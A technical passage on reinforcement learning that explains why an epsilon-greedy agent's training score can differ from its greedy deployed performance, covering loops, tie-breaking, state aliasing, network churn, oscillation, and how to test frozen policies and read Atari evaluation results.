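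Suppose an agent trains on the two routes with an epsilon of 0.5 and will be deployed with 0.01. Ordinary Sarsa would learn a cost of 90.6 for the bridge and 25.6 for the detour, so the agent would choose the detour. With ε_d set to 0.01, the agent learns 12.4 for the bridge and 16.1 for the detour from the same kind of experience, and chooses the bridge. If it will be deployed with an epsilon of 0.1 instead, the same method gives 32.8 for the bridge and 17.3 for the detour, and the agent chooses the detour.

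At a training epsilon of 0.1, an agent that follows Q-learning's route earns 15.5 less reward per episode than one on the detour, or about 155,000 less over 10,000 training episodes. The greedy agent later takes six fewer steps per episode, so it needs nearly 26,000 deployed episodes to make up the difference. If reward earned in training counts and the deployment is shorter than that, learning the detour with Sarsa earns more overall, even though Q-learning finds the better greedy policy.

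## Why a greedy policy can fail where its training policy succeeded

On the bridge and the cliff, random actions lowered the agent's reward, so it did better once they stopped. But random actions can also help, by occasionally freeing an agent that a flaw in its greedy policy has left stuck. The training score then stays high even though the greedy policy cannot complete the task. In deployment, without random actions, the agent stays stuck and the deployment gap is negative.

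### The loop

Two neighbouring cells, A and B, are enough to show this. In each cell, one of the four actions leads out to the goal, one leads to the other cell, and two run into a wall. The agent's table wrongly gives the highest Q-value in A to the move to B, and the highest in B to the move to A. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

The greedy policy walks back and forth until time runs out. An epsilon-greedy agent draws the exit with probability ε/4 at each step, so its completion rate is

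1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰.

| Epsilon | Chance of leaving, per step | Completion rate | Deployment gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 92.0% | −92.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.25% | 71.6% | −71.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.25% | 22.1% | −22.1 |
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 0% | 0 |

On the bridge, lowering epsilon from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the completion rate from 76.6% to 97.5% without any change in the table. Here the same decay lowers it from 92.0% to 22.1%. A training score that falls as epsilon decays is therefore a warning that the greedy policy may fail, but a long time limit can hide the drop. With 1,000 steps per episode, an agent with an epsilon of 0.01 would still escape the loop 91.8% of the time.

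### What a negative gap proves

The gap formula multiplies epsilon by the difference between V(s) and the mean of Q(s, a), both true values of the greedy policy, and sums the result over the states that the epsilon-greedy agent visits. In the loop, V(s) is 0 in both cells because the greedy policy never gets out. The exit action has a Q-value of 1 and the other three actions have 0, so a random action is worth 0.25 on average, which is 0.25 more than the greedy action. At an epsilon of 0.1, an episode lasts 36.8 steps on average, and the gap is 0.1 × (0 − 0.25) × 36.8 = −0.92, as in the table.

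By the same formula, an optimal greedy policy in a fully observed MDP cannot have a negative gap, so a negative gap too large to be chance proves that the greedy policy is not optimal. It also proves that the epsilon-greedy agent reaches at least one state where V(s) is below the mean of Q(s, a). In that state, the greedy action is worse on average than one picked uniformly at random, and correcting it would improve the policy.

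The greedy policy can get stuck in a loop even when the gap is positive. Suppose nine episodes in ten start on the bridge and the tenth starts in the loop. The greedy agent completes 90% of them. With an epsilon of 0.1, the agent completes 76.6% of the episodes that start on the bridge and 92.0% of those that start in the loop, or 78.1% overall. The gap is 11.9 points in favour of the greedy policy, even though it fails every episode that starts in the loop.

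In a deterministic task, a greedy agent that returns to a state it has already visited in the same episode will repeat the same path forever, so a loop can be found by logging the states of a failed greedy episode and looking for the first repeat. In a task with random transitions, the states to check are those where the greedy agent spends a much larger share of its time than the training agent did. The fix depends on why the table or network gives the wrong action the highest value in those states.

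### Values that have not settled

With a discount factor below 1, a greedy policy cannot loop between A and B once the Q-table has converged. If the best action in A leads to B without a reward, its entry q should be γ times the highest entry in B. If the best action in B leads back to A without a reward, its entry should be γq. Then q = γ²q, so q must be 0, and the greedy policy would take the exit, which is worth 1. Positive entries along a loop without rewards are therefore a sign of unfinished learning, at least for a lookup table in a fully observed task.

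Such errors can last for many steps. Suppose the entries for the exit are already correct at 1, but those for moving to the other cell are still at their optimistic starting value of 2, and those for the bumps are lower. With γ at 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.1, the agent's first move from A to B lowers that entry from 2 to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.95 × 2 = 1.99. The agent walks back and forth for about 260 steps before the exit has the highest entry, or about 1,300 steps with γ at 0.99.

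During training, the agent can leave the loop in two ways: a random action may reach the exit, and each pass lowers the Q-values that keep it there. Deployment usually removes both. If training stops 100 steps too early, the deployed agent stays in the loop forever, even though it would have corrected itself within a few more episodes of learning.

The typical symptom is a greedy score that changes a lot from one saved Q-table to the next and improves with more training. The remedy is to raise epsilon if it has decayed to almost zero, then keep training with epsilon above zero until the greedy score stops improving.

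### Ties broken in a fixed order

A greedy policy can fail even when every value in its Q-table is correct. Suppose the agent learns completion rates without a discount. As with the bumps on the bridge, no action then lowers the completion rate the agent can still achieve, so all four entries in each cell of the loop equal 1. Many programs break such ties by taking the first action with the highest value. If that action is a bump or the move to the other cell, the agent never leaves. If the program breaks ties at random at every step, the agent picks the exit a quarter of the time and is practically certain to get out within 100 steps.

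Ties also occur in states the agent has never visited, where every Q-value is still at its initial value. During training, random actions can take the agent into such a state and out again. A greedy agent that reaches one after a small change in the task keeps choosing the first action on the list.

If this is the problem, the highest Q-values in the faulty state are exactly equal, and renumbering the actions changes the greedy policy's score. Breaking ties at random is a quick fix. Where delay matters, a discount or a small penalty per step is better because it makes the exit strictly preferable. With γ = 0.95, exiting is worth 1 and moving to the other cell is worth 0.95.

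### States that look alike

A better Q-table or tie-breaking rule would fix the failures described so far, but not those caused by state aliasing, where the agent cannot tell two states apart.

In a corridor of three cells with the goal in the middle, an agent starts in the left or right cell with equal probability and cannot tell the two apart. It can move up, down, left or right, but up and down run into walls. It needs to go right from the left cell and left from the right cell, but its Q-table has only one row for both. If "right" has the highest entry, the greedy agent succeeds from the left cell and bumps into the end wall forever from the right one. It completes half of its episodes, as would an agent that always went left. With an epsilon of 0.1 and a limit of 100 steps per episode, random actions get the agent out of the right cell 92.0% of the time, which raises its completion rate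 to 96.0%. With an epsilon of 0.01, the completion rate is 61.1%.

A memoryless agent, whose action depends only on its current observation, does best here by going left or right with equal probability at every step, which takes two steps on average from either side. Without a time limit, the epsilon-greedy agent would need 20.5 steps on average at an epsilon of 0.1, and only four at an epsilon of 1. Every fully observed MDP with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has an optimal policy that never randomizes. The corridor has one too, but the agent would have to know which cell it is in to follow it. The negative gap therefore still proves that a better policy exists for an agent that sees the true state, but not that more training would help this agent find one.

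Training also makes the policy look better than it is because the greedy action keeps changing. While "right" is the greedy action and epsilon is 0.1, episodes that start in the left cell end almost at once, but those that start in the right cell last much longer. Most of the agent's experience therefore comes from the right cell, and in its data "left" leads to the goal in 97% of tries and "right" in only 3%. The updates raise the entry for "left" until it becomes the greedy action, and then the proportions reverse. With a constant learning rate, the agent keeps switching, and each switch lets a stuck episode finish. When training stops, the greedy action stays fixed at whichever direction has the higher value, and the deployed agent fails half of its episodes.

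Logging the agent's observations alongside the true states reveals aliasing. In a deterministic task, aliasing is present if the same action had different results under the same observation. The best remedy is to give the agent the missing information or some memory. In the corridor, the agent only has to remember whether it bumped. Going right first, and then left after a bump, takes 1.5 steps on average, fewer than the best random policy. If the agent can be given neither the information nor memory, the deployed policy needs some randomness.

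### Friend or foe

Leike and colleagues observed this kind of failure in a gridworld called friend or foe. The agent enters a room with two boxes, one of which contains a reward. In the green room a friend has placed the reward, in the red room a foe has, and in the white room its position is random. The friend and foe both predict the agent's choice from its earlier choices, giving more weight to recent ones. The friend puts the reward in the box it expects the agent to choose, and the foe puts it in the box the agent seems least likely to choose.

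In the green room, the agent should pick a box and stick to it. In the red room, sticking to one box is the worst it can do, because the foe soon learns to leave that box empty. An agent that could see the foe's prediction would open the other box every time. The agents in the experiment could not see it, and their networks had no memory of earlier episodes, so the best they could do was choose at random. Leike and colleagues therefore compared them with the best policy that stays the same from one episode to the next.

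Rainbow and A2C were trained separately in each room for a million steps. A2C learns the probabilities of its actions directly instead of deriving them from Q-values, so its policy can remain random without epsilon. Rainbow's epsilon fell linearly from 1.0 to 0.01 over the first 900,000 steps. In the friendly and neutral rooms, Rainbow did well in most runs. In the foe's room, it learned to move up into a wall and stay there until a random action took it left or right. The random action effectively chose the box, and the foe could not predict it.

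This strategy worked reasonably well while epsilon was high, but poorly once epsilon had fallen to 0.01. If one sideways move settles the choice, the agent makes it with probability ε/2 at each step. At an epsilon of 0.1, it waits 20 steps on average and almost always reaches a box within the 100-step limit. At 0.01, it reaches one in only 39% of episodes, and it loses a point for every step it waits. A greedy copy would stand at the wall for the whole episode. A2C learned a stochastic policy and solved all three rooms almost optimally.

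Leike and colleagues describe Rainbow as exploiting its own exploration mechanism, but the Q-learning update gives no credit for future random actions. The target for bumping into the wall is −1 plus 0.99 times the highest Q-value in the same state. If bumping has that highest value, each bump lowers it towards −100, until one of the boxes has a higher value. The agent therefore probably preferred the wall only temporarily, while both boxes had low values, because the foe punished whichever box became the greedy choice.

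### How one update changes many greedy actions

A table at least confines each update to one entry. A neural network does not, because all its Q-values depend on shared weights. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, use the word "churn" for the changes that an update causes in states outside the batch of training data. When the network learns from an error in Q(s, a), another value Q(x, b) changes by about

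α × k × (error in Q(s, a)),

where k measures how far the two values depend on the same weights. (Formally, it is the dot product of their gradients.) In a lookup table, k is zero for any two different entries. With a learning rate of 0.01, a k of 0.5 and an error of 1, the other value moves by 0.005. If the two best actions in state x differ by only 0.001, that can be enough to change the greedy action there.

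Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often network updates change the greedy action in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*. They trained two descendants of DQN, DoubleDQN and R2D2, on 15 Atari video games and compared each network before and after a single update. One update changed the greedy action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2. Over the ten million updates of a typical run, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times. They also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10% of states, and the median answer was 1,000, when the correct answer is about one.

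Late in training, when the score no longer improved, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. Many of these changes are harmless, because several actions often lead to the same result. In Pong, the agent's greedy actions kept changing while it played almost perfectly.

Schaul and colleagues found that churn persisted when they fixed the data and when they replaced Q-learning's moving targets with actual returns. It dropped sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear function, and it increased with network depth. They conclude that churn requires both a network in which each update can affect every state and a noisy learning process. Small differences between Q-values also contribute, since an algorithm that widens them reduced churn substantially.

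Churn matters to the deployment gap because it acts as a form of exploration. Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN in four ways. With epsilon set to 0 after the first 2% of training, the agent did about as well in many games as with the usual 0.01. They also removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour by having it act with an older copy of the network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames. This sometimes lowered the score even with epsilon at 0.01. When they removed both the random actions and the churn, performance collapsed in most games.

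During training, updates to the weights keep changing the greedy policy, so an agent seldom stays in a loop for long, even with epsilon at zero. For example, if each update changed the greedy action in a random tenth of states, a given state would keep its action through 25 updates only 7% of the time. Once the weights are frozen for deployment, the greedy policy no longer changes, and any loops it contains are permanent.

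In a post titled *Evaluation reward lower than training when exploration is zero*, a user of the Ray software library reported that evaluation reward stayed consistently below training reward, even though epsilon had reached 0 after 600,000 steps and the environment was deterministic and identical in both settings. Random actions could no longer explain the difference. It may have come from continued weight updates during training, or from a difference in how the software runs training and evaluation. The thread contains no answer, but running the same frozen weights in both settings would distinguish between the two explanations.

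Lange and colleagues trained a purely greedy agent on the physical pole. Changes to the network may have helped this agent too, because each refit between episodes could change its greedy policy. Lange and colleagues endorse an epsilon of 0 only for tasks with a shaped reward, which this task had.

Tang and Berseth's CHAIN, one of several methods for reducing churn, adds a penalty to the training objective for changing the network's outputs on a second batch of data, which the update is not meant to affect. It reduced churn and improved learning in a range of games and simulated robots. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) includes churn reduction among the remedies for plasticity loss, a network's declining ability to learn from new data. But less churn also means less exploration, so a schedule tuned with churn present may need a higher epsilon once churn is reduced.

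Another approach is to make the policy less sensitive to small errors. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) studies differences between separately trained agents, which have a similar cause. It uses softmax policies, which change gradually with the Q-values, and proves that the difference between two such policies is bounded if their randomness grows in proportion to the disagreement between their Q-values. The algorithm estimates that disagreement from two networks trained side by side. On 18 simulated control tasks, it made independently trained policies up to a hundred times more similar and cut the variance of their returns by about half, but slowed learning modestly. These tasks have continuous actions, so the result does not carry over directly to DQN.

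Some errors remain even without churn. *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* (2025) computed true Q-values for a pole-balancing task and found that they jump sharply between some almost identical pole angles, even though nothing in the task was random. A network fitted to such values averages across the jumps, so near a jump it can favour the wrong action however long it trains.

### Oscillation between policies

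Oscillation is more systematic than churn, which is mostly noise. In oscillation, each greedy policy generates data that make another policy look better, as in the corridor. A table with one row for two cells is the simplest case of function approximation, where several states share a parameter.

The usual explanation divides the possible parameter settings into regions, one for each greedy policy. Within a region, the policy and therefore the data stay the same, and the updates pull the parameters towards a fixed target point. Learning can settle at that point if it lies inside the region. Otherwise, the parameters cross into a neighbouring region, where the policy and the target point change. If two neighbouring regions each push the parameters into the other, the parameters converge to the boundary while the greedy policy keeps switching. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement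 Learning* (2018) calls this chattering and warns that the policies involved are not guaranteed to be any good.

Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, show that the outcome of training can vary unpredictably between runs. They ran a simplified DQN three times on a task with two states and two actions. It computed Q-values as a weighted sum of two features, which could represent the optimal Q-values exactly. All three runs started from the same weights, whose greedy policy was optimal. One run converged to the optimal policy, another converged to an inferior one, and the third ended up oscillating between two inferior policies.

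They then proved that if the parameters stay bounded, the pulls within the regions, together with a suitable blend of them on the boundaries, describe all the long-run behavior possible for such an algorithm. With a lookup table, all the pulls lead to the optimal Q-values, but with shared parameters there can be several resting points, and which one a run reaches depends on chance. The pulls change suddenly at the boundaries because, under epsilon-greedy exploration, a change in the greedy action abruptly changes the data.

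The oscillating run's training score averages over two policies, but the network saved for deployment contains only one of them, possibly the worse one. A sign of this oscillation is that the greedy score alternates between a few levels from one checkpoint to the next, instead of scattering as it does with churn.

*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) shows that learning can converge reliably to an arbitrarily bad policy, even when the function approximator can represent the optimal policy and the learning targets are complete returns instead of estimates.

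Changing epsilon has no consistent effect. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation* (Lim and Lee, 2025) gives an example with one state and two actions in which Q-learning converges to the inferior action when epsilon is below about 0.1. Above that value, a second solution appears whose greedy policy is optimal, but Q-learning cannot converge to it because it is unstable and the updates drive the parameters away.

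More exploration does help in an example from *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (Mehta and Meyn, 2026). The task also has two states and two actions, and the features again include the true Q-function. The agent minimizes a cost, with a discount factor of 0.75. When the training policy is a nearly greedy softmax with an added epsilon of 0.001, Q-learning has two stable solutions. In 500 runs from the same starting point, about half went to each. With purely random actions, only the good solution remains. Mehta and Meyn have no theory to explain this, and they show that training on random actions can make Q-learning diverge on other tasks.

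The two solutions differ greatly in quality. With Mehta and Meyn's transition probabilities and costs, the expected cost from the first state is 2.92 under the optimal policy and 6.56 under the inferior one. Adding random actions with an epsilon of 0.1 raises the inferior policy's cost to 6.77. The deployment gap is therefore slightly positive, and comparing the greedy and epsilon-greedy versions of this agent would not reveal that another run could have found a policy with less than half the expected cost.

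Changing the policy less often may help. *Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) examined PPO, a method that adjusts a policy directly, on a small grid called Four Rooms. PPO changed its policy in response to early, inaccurate value estimates and began to avoid some regions, so it never collected the data that would have corrected those estimates. Around the 80th iteration, it lost much of what it had learned. The paper proposes keeping the policy under evaluation fixed while a separate policy gathers data, and updating the fixed policy only when the value estimates have nearly stopped changing. In this experiment, the first update came after 30 rounds. The paper did not test whether the same rule would stop a deep Q-network from oscillating.

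Mehta and Meyn's simpler recommendation is to train several times, test the greedy policy from each run, and keep the best. If half of all runs reach the good solution, the chance that five runs all miss it is only about 3%. Repetition doesn't help when every run converges to the same bad policy. In Gopalan and Thoppe's second example, Q-learning always converges to the worst of the four deterministic policies, whatever its starting point. No number of runs or choice of checkpoint would help there, and the practitioner would have to change the features.

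## Measuring the gap before deployment

The deployment gap can be positive or negative, and a training score does not show which. A practitioner can measure the gap by freezing the Q-values and running the same agent with and without random actions.

### A test on frozen Q-values

1. Save the Q-table or the network's weights and turn learning off.
2. Choose the values of epsilon to compare. Include zero, the value planned for deployment, the final training value and a very small value such as 0.01.
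3. Draw start states the way deployment will, and seed the random number generators with numbers that training never used. Use the same start states for every epsilon, so that a lucky draw of easy starts cannot favour one of them.
4. Run whole episodes with the time limit and the rewards that will apply in deployment.
5. Record the start state, return, length and ending of each episode.
6. Subtract the epsilon-greedy result from the greedy result, once for completion and once for return.

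How an episode ends matters because different faults produce different endings. Agents fail on the bridge only by falling and in the loop only by running out of time, so two agents with the same completion rate may need opposite fixes.

A policy can also be optimal for the discounted return used in training and still complete fewer episodes than another policy. The blog post *OpenAI Gym's FrozenLake* analyses a slippery grid of 16 cells with holes in it, where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. The best policy for a discount factor of 0.95 reaches the goal in 78% of episodes. The best policy without a discount reaches it in 82.4%, because it can make slower, safer moves without reducing its return.

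Average return does not show how often rare, severe failures occur. On the bridge with a penalty of 100 for a fall, an agent with an epsilon of 0.01 has an average return of −12.4 per episode, against −10 for the greedy policy. One episode in 40 ends in a fall, but a slightly slower crossing with no falls could give the same average. A report should therefore give the worst return, the average return of the worst 5% of episodes and a count of each kind of failure.

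### What the training curve averages over

Each point on a training curve is usually an average over many episodes, during which both the Q-values and epsilon change. Suppose epsilon falls steadily from 0.1 to zero over the last 1,000 training episodes while the Q-table stays the same. The average completion rate is then 88% on the bridge, where the greedy policy completes every crossing, and 63% in the loop, where the greedy policy never gets out. Someone who saw only these two averages would expect both agents to work most of the time.

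The FrozenLake example shows how far apart training and deployed scores can be. In one run the agent acted entirely at random for 500,000 episodes, and its average reward never exceeded 0.08 in any block of 100 episodes. The agent then ran 100 batches of 1,000 test episodes with its Q-table frozen and epsilon set to zero. This greedy policy succeeded about 78% of the time, as often as the optimal policy for that discount factor.

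In another run, epsilon was multiplied by 0.9999 each episode, and the training curve levelled off after about 60,000 episodes. The greedy action in one state changed at about that time, but the true values of the two actions were 0.153 and 0.147, so the change hardly mattered. Most of the late rise in the curve probably came from the falling epsilon.

### Reading completion against epsilon

With frozen Q-values, any difference between the test results beyond chance comes from epsilon alone. On a graph of completion rate against epsilon, the bridge curve starts at the top left and falls almost in a straight line, by about 2.5 points for each 0.01 of epsilon. The loop curve starts at the bottom left, rises by 22 points over the first 0.01, and flattens out near the top. The table adds the previous section's mixed task, in which 10% of episodes start in the loop, and a second mixed task in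 which 20% do.

| Epsilon | Bridge | Loop | 90% bridge, 10% loop | 80% bridge, 20% loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 97.5% | 22.1% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.05 | 87.9% | 71.6% | 86.3% | 84.6% |
| 0.1 | 76.6% | 92.0% | 78.1% | 79.7% |
| 0.2 | 56.5% | 99.4% | 60.8% | 65.1% |

If the curve falls from its left end, random actions harm the agent on balance. Dividing the measured gap by epsilon and by the average episode length gives the average loss per random draw, which is 0.25 on the bridge.

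A curve that rises from the left means the greedy policy gets stuck somewhere, for one of the reasons in the previous section. The records of greedy episodes that ran out of time should show where.

A flat curve is harder to interpret. It may mean that random actions hardly matter, or that their benefits and harms cancel. In the task with 10% loop starts, the curve is flat between 0 and 0.01 because the crossings lost on the bridge offset the escapes from the loop. Splitting the results by start state separates the two effects. With 20% loop starts, the curve rises and then falls, and an epsilon of 0.05 performs better than either 0 or 0.1. Repairing the loop would be better than keeping that epsilon, since a repaired greedy policy would complete every episode.

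Testing with epsilon at exactly zero is essential. For the loop, extending a straight line through the completion rates at 0.1 and 0.05 gives 51% at zero, but the true rate is 0%.

### How many episodes to run

If an agent fails with probability p in each independent episode, it gets through n episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

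p ≈ 3/n.

If a policy completes n independent test episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, where 3 approximates the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996). A tester therefore needs about 3,000 episodes without a failure to bound the rate at 1 in 1,000. Each failure raises the number of episodes required.

| Failures in n episodes | Upper bound on the failure rate | Episodes needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 |
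|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

The tester should fix n in advance, because adding episodes until the bound looks good enough raises the chance of passing an agent that should fail above 5%. The bound also needs to suit the scale of the deployment. An agent that runs 10,000 episodes a day at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 fails about ten times a day.

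Small tests provide little evidence about rare failures. An agent that completes 30 test episodes without failing could still plausibly have a failure rate of 9.5%, and after only ten such episodes the rate could be 26%. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages rewards over ten episodes to compare agents in the game Breakout before and after a change of colours. Ten episodes may be enough to detect a collapse in the score, but not to certify an agent as safe.

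Estimating the gap takes more episodes than detecting a large fault. With n episodes for each policy, the 95% margin of error for the difference between completion rates p₁ and p₂ is about

1.96 × √( (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n ).

The greedy policy never fails on the bridge, so it adds nothing to this margin. Measuring the gap to within one percentage point takes about 930 episodes at an epsilon of 0.01 and 6,900 at 0.1, where outcomes vary more. With 30 episodes per policy, an epsilon of 0.01 causes no failures in 47% of tests, and those tests show no gap even though the true gap is 2.5 points. The formula treats the two sets of episodes as independent, so the true margin is usually smaller when they share start states.

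### When a thousand episodes are one

All these calculations assume independent episodes. A deterministic policy in a deterministic environment produces the same episode every time it starts from the same state, so 3,000 greedy crossings of the bridge from the first cell provide only one independent observation.

In that case, n is the number of start states, drawn independently from those that deployment will produce. If there are only a few possible start states, the tester can run each one once and calculate the completion rate exactly. If there are many, the rule of 3/n applies to the sample. Episodes from the same start state can differ if ties are broken randomly or the environment is random. Setting epsilon above zero also makes them differ, but it changes the policy under test, even though it is easy to do.

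### Variation between training runs

Testing one frozen network 3,000 times gives a precise estimate for that network. It gives almost no information about what the same schedule would produce with another random seed. For m training runs with n test episodes each, the standard error of the average score is

√( σ_run²/m + σ_episode²/(mn) ),

where σ_run is the standard deviation of the true scores of different runs, and σ_episode is the standard deviation of single episodes within a run. Suppose the average completion rate is 80%, which makes σ_episode about 40 percentage points, and σ_run is 10 points. Five runs with 100 test episodes each give a standard error of 4.8 points. Increasing the test to 10,000 episodes per run lowers it only to 4.5, whereas ten runs with 100 episodes each lower it to 3.4.

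The variation between runs depends heavily on the learning method. Iradukunda and colleagues trained a DQN and a tabular Q-learner on their power-allocation task, with ten seeds each. The standard deviation of throughput between seeds was about 24 times as large for the DQN. (The paper reports a variance ratio of about 25, but its test statistic gives 584, whose square root is about 24.) The DQN's average throughput was not significantly different from that of a rule that always gives every user equal power, so a single lucky seed could have falsely suggested that the DQN was better.

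A team that will deploy one particular network needs to test that network over many episodes to see how much its performance varies. If the team is choosing a decay schedule, or will retrain the agent every month, it needs many training runs to see how much performance varies from one run to the next.

Picking the best of several networks introduces another bias. If ten networks all have a true completion rate of 80% and each gets 30 test episodes, the best will score about 90% on average. The winner needs a second test with fresh episodes, and only the second score counts. The same applies to picking the best checkpoint from one run.

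### From the first deep Q-network to smaller test epsilons

Atari games have been a standard test for Q-learning with neural networks for over a decade, and the history of how they were scored shows how much the choice of test policy matters. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the DQN and tested it on seven games. During training, epsilon fell linearly from 1 to 0.1 over the first million of 10 million frames, then stayed at 0.1.

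*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) extended the work to 49 games and kept the schedule. It reports training for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. At 60 frames per second, 50 million frames last less than ten days. The figures agree if a "frame" is one decision by the agent, which covers four frames on the screen. On that reading, epsilon reached 0.1 after a million decisions, or 2% of the run.

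In the final test by Mnih and colleagues, the agent played each game 30 times, for up to five minutes each time, with epsilon at 0.05. The published scores therefore measure neither the greedy policy nor the policy the agent followed for most of training. The figure captioned "Training curves" also shows results from separate tests at an epsilon of 0.05. Training episodes ended whenever the agent lost a life, and training rewards counted only as +1, 0 or −1, so a training return would not have been comparable with a game score.

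"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning" tested each trained agent on 30 plays of a game, with randomness added to reduce the risk of overfitting during evaluation. Atari games in the emulator are deterministic and always start in the same state, so a greedy agent would otherwise play the same game 30 times. Each test game therefore began with a random number of idle actions, up to 30. That allows at most 31 different starts, and 30 random draws include only about 19 distinct ones on average. Random actions during play supplied the remaining variety.

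Later agents used far fewer random actions. In *Dopamine*, a software framework for this research, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) list a training epsilon of 0.01 and a test epsilon of 0.001 for C51, Rainbow and IQN, three successors of DQN. They list 0.01 as the test epsilon of the original DQN, but the original paper gives 0.05. Some later work still tested at 0.05, including *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (2018), which tested its agents on 30 episodes.

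An agent makes 4,500 decisions in five minutes of play. With an epsilon of 0.05, about 225 of them are chosen at random, compared with four or five at 0.001. Part of the reported difference between a successor's score and the original DQN's score may therefore come from the epsilon used in testing.

### Sticky actions

Most of this work uses the Arcade Learning Environment. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) argued for moving the randomness from the agent into the game. Its method is called sticky actions. At every frame, the emulator ignores the agent's choice with probability 0.25 and instead repeats the action it executed on the previous frame. The chance that a new action has still not taken effect after k frames is 0.25ᵏ, or 0.4% after four frames, and the average delay is a third of a frame.

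They showed why this is needed with an algorithm called the Brute, which treats the whole history of an episode as its state and replays the best action sequence it has found. It cannot handle situations it has not seen, but it rarely encounters any in a deterministic game. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes of 50-million-frame training runs.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
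|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beat DQN on two of these three games without sticky actions. Adding sticky actions removed most of the Brute's score but changed DQN's little. Random start states would not have revealed this weakness, because the game remains deterministic after the start.

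Uniformly random actions, as in epsilon-greedy testing, also prevent an agent from relying on memorised actions. But Machado and colleagues point out that they can badly disrupt a good policy. In the game Q\*bert, one wrong move can send the character off a pyramid, much like a random action on the bridge. A sticky action only prolongs an action the agent chose, so the agent can prepare for it, for instance by standing still before it reaches an edge. A Q-learning agent can also learn to allow for sticky actions, as it can for slipping motors, because it records the action it intended.

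Sticky actions help measure the deployment gap mainly because they make repeated greedy episodes differ, so a tester can set epsilon to zero and still collect thousands of useful episodes. However, they only suit a deployment with some comparable randomness. If the real system is deterministic, sticky actions may free the agent during testing from loops that will trap it in deployment.

An agent can still get stuck in a loop with sticky actions, where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) gives an example from Breakout, where the player must press "Fire" to launch a new ball after losing a life. If the greedy policy always picks another action, the emulator can only repeat that one, and the ball never appears. Suppose just one of the 18 available actions launches the ball. Random draws take an average of 24 seconds of play to select it at an epsilon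 of 0.05, and 20 minutes at 0.001. The agent's score may therefore depend on the test epsilon and the time limit as much as on what it has learned.

### Scores from training or from separate tests

Machado and colleagues also proposed dropping the separate test and reporting the average score of the last 100 training episodes, ideally at several points in the run. They reasoned that a reinforcement learning agent should perform well while it learns. They set the final epsilon to 0.01 instead of DQN's 0.1 because the reported score now came from the training policy. They added that epsilon-greedy policies tend to do better than greedy ones on these games, so an agent would not necessarily score higher in a test without exploration.

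The proposal reveals instability that the common practice of reporting the best checkpoint hides. In the game Centipede, a Sarsa agent with hand-designed features averaged 15,600 points after 100 million frames but only 1,189 after 200 million, a drop that the best-checkpoint score would have hidden. Machado and colleagues also noted that the original DQN results came from a single training run per game. The published error bars therefore show the spread over 30 test episodes, not between training runs. In Machado and colleagues' own five runs per game, DQN averaged 2,867 on Asterix, with a standard deviation of 1,355 between runs.

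The last 100 training episodes are close to what users will experience if the agent keeps learning after deployment. If its weights are frozen, however, the score from those episodes is a poor substitute for a test, because the weights still change during them and epsilon stays above zero. That score is not enough to determine whether the agent will perform better or worse after deployment, or by how much.

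Recent work uses both methods of scoring. *Deep Double Q-learning* adopts sticky actions but keeps separate tests. Its training epsilon falls from 1 to 0.01 over a million decisions. After every 250,000 training decisions, the agent plays a test of 125,000 decisions at an epsilon of 0.001. The paper uses five seeds for each of 57 games. An agent that survives to the 30-minute episode limit completes only four episodes in such a test, so the precision of the scores varies between games.

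*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) also uses sticky actions and five runs per game, but it reports the average return over the last 10% of training instead of running separate tests. Its agent explores through random noise in its network rather than epsilon-greedy action selection, so setting epsilon to zero would not make it greedy. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) also takes its scores from training logs, with sticky actions, 57 games and three seeds.

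*AtariBench* (2026), which tests vision-language models on Atari games, addresses a different source of noise, the varying length of tests. Tests used to end when a model lost its last life, so their length depended on how much risk the model took, and scores varied widely between runs. The benchmark now gives every model 30 seconds of play and restarts the game immediately if it ends early. The fixed period makes scores easier to compare, but the restarts soften the penalty for failure, so a deployment test should count early endings separately.

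### Exploration settings in software

A test is valid only if the software runs the policy the tester intended. In the epsilon-greedy module of Ray's RLlib library, the function that selects an action explores unless the calling program sets `explore` to false. The default schedule ends at an epsilon of 0.05, so a tester who forgets to do so will measure the policy at 0.05. This makes the perfect bridge agent look flawed and the useless loop agent look fairly good.

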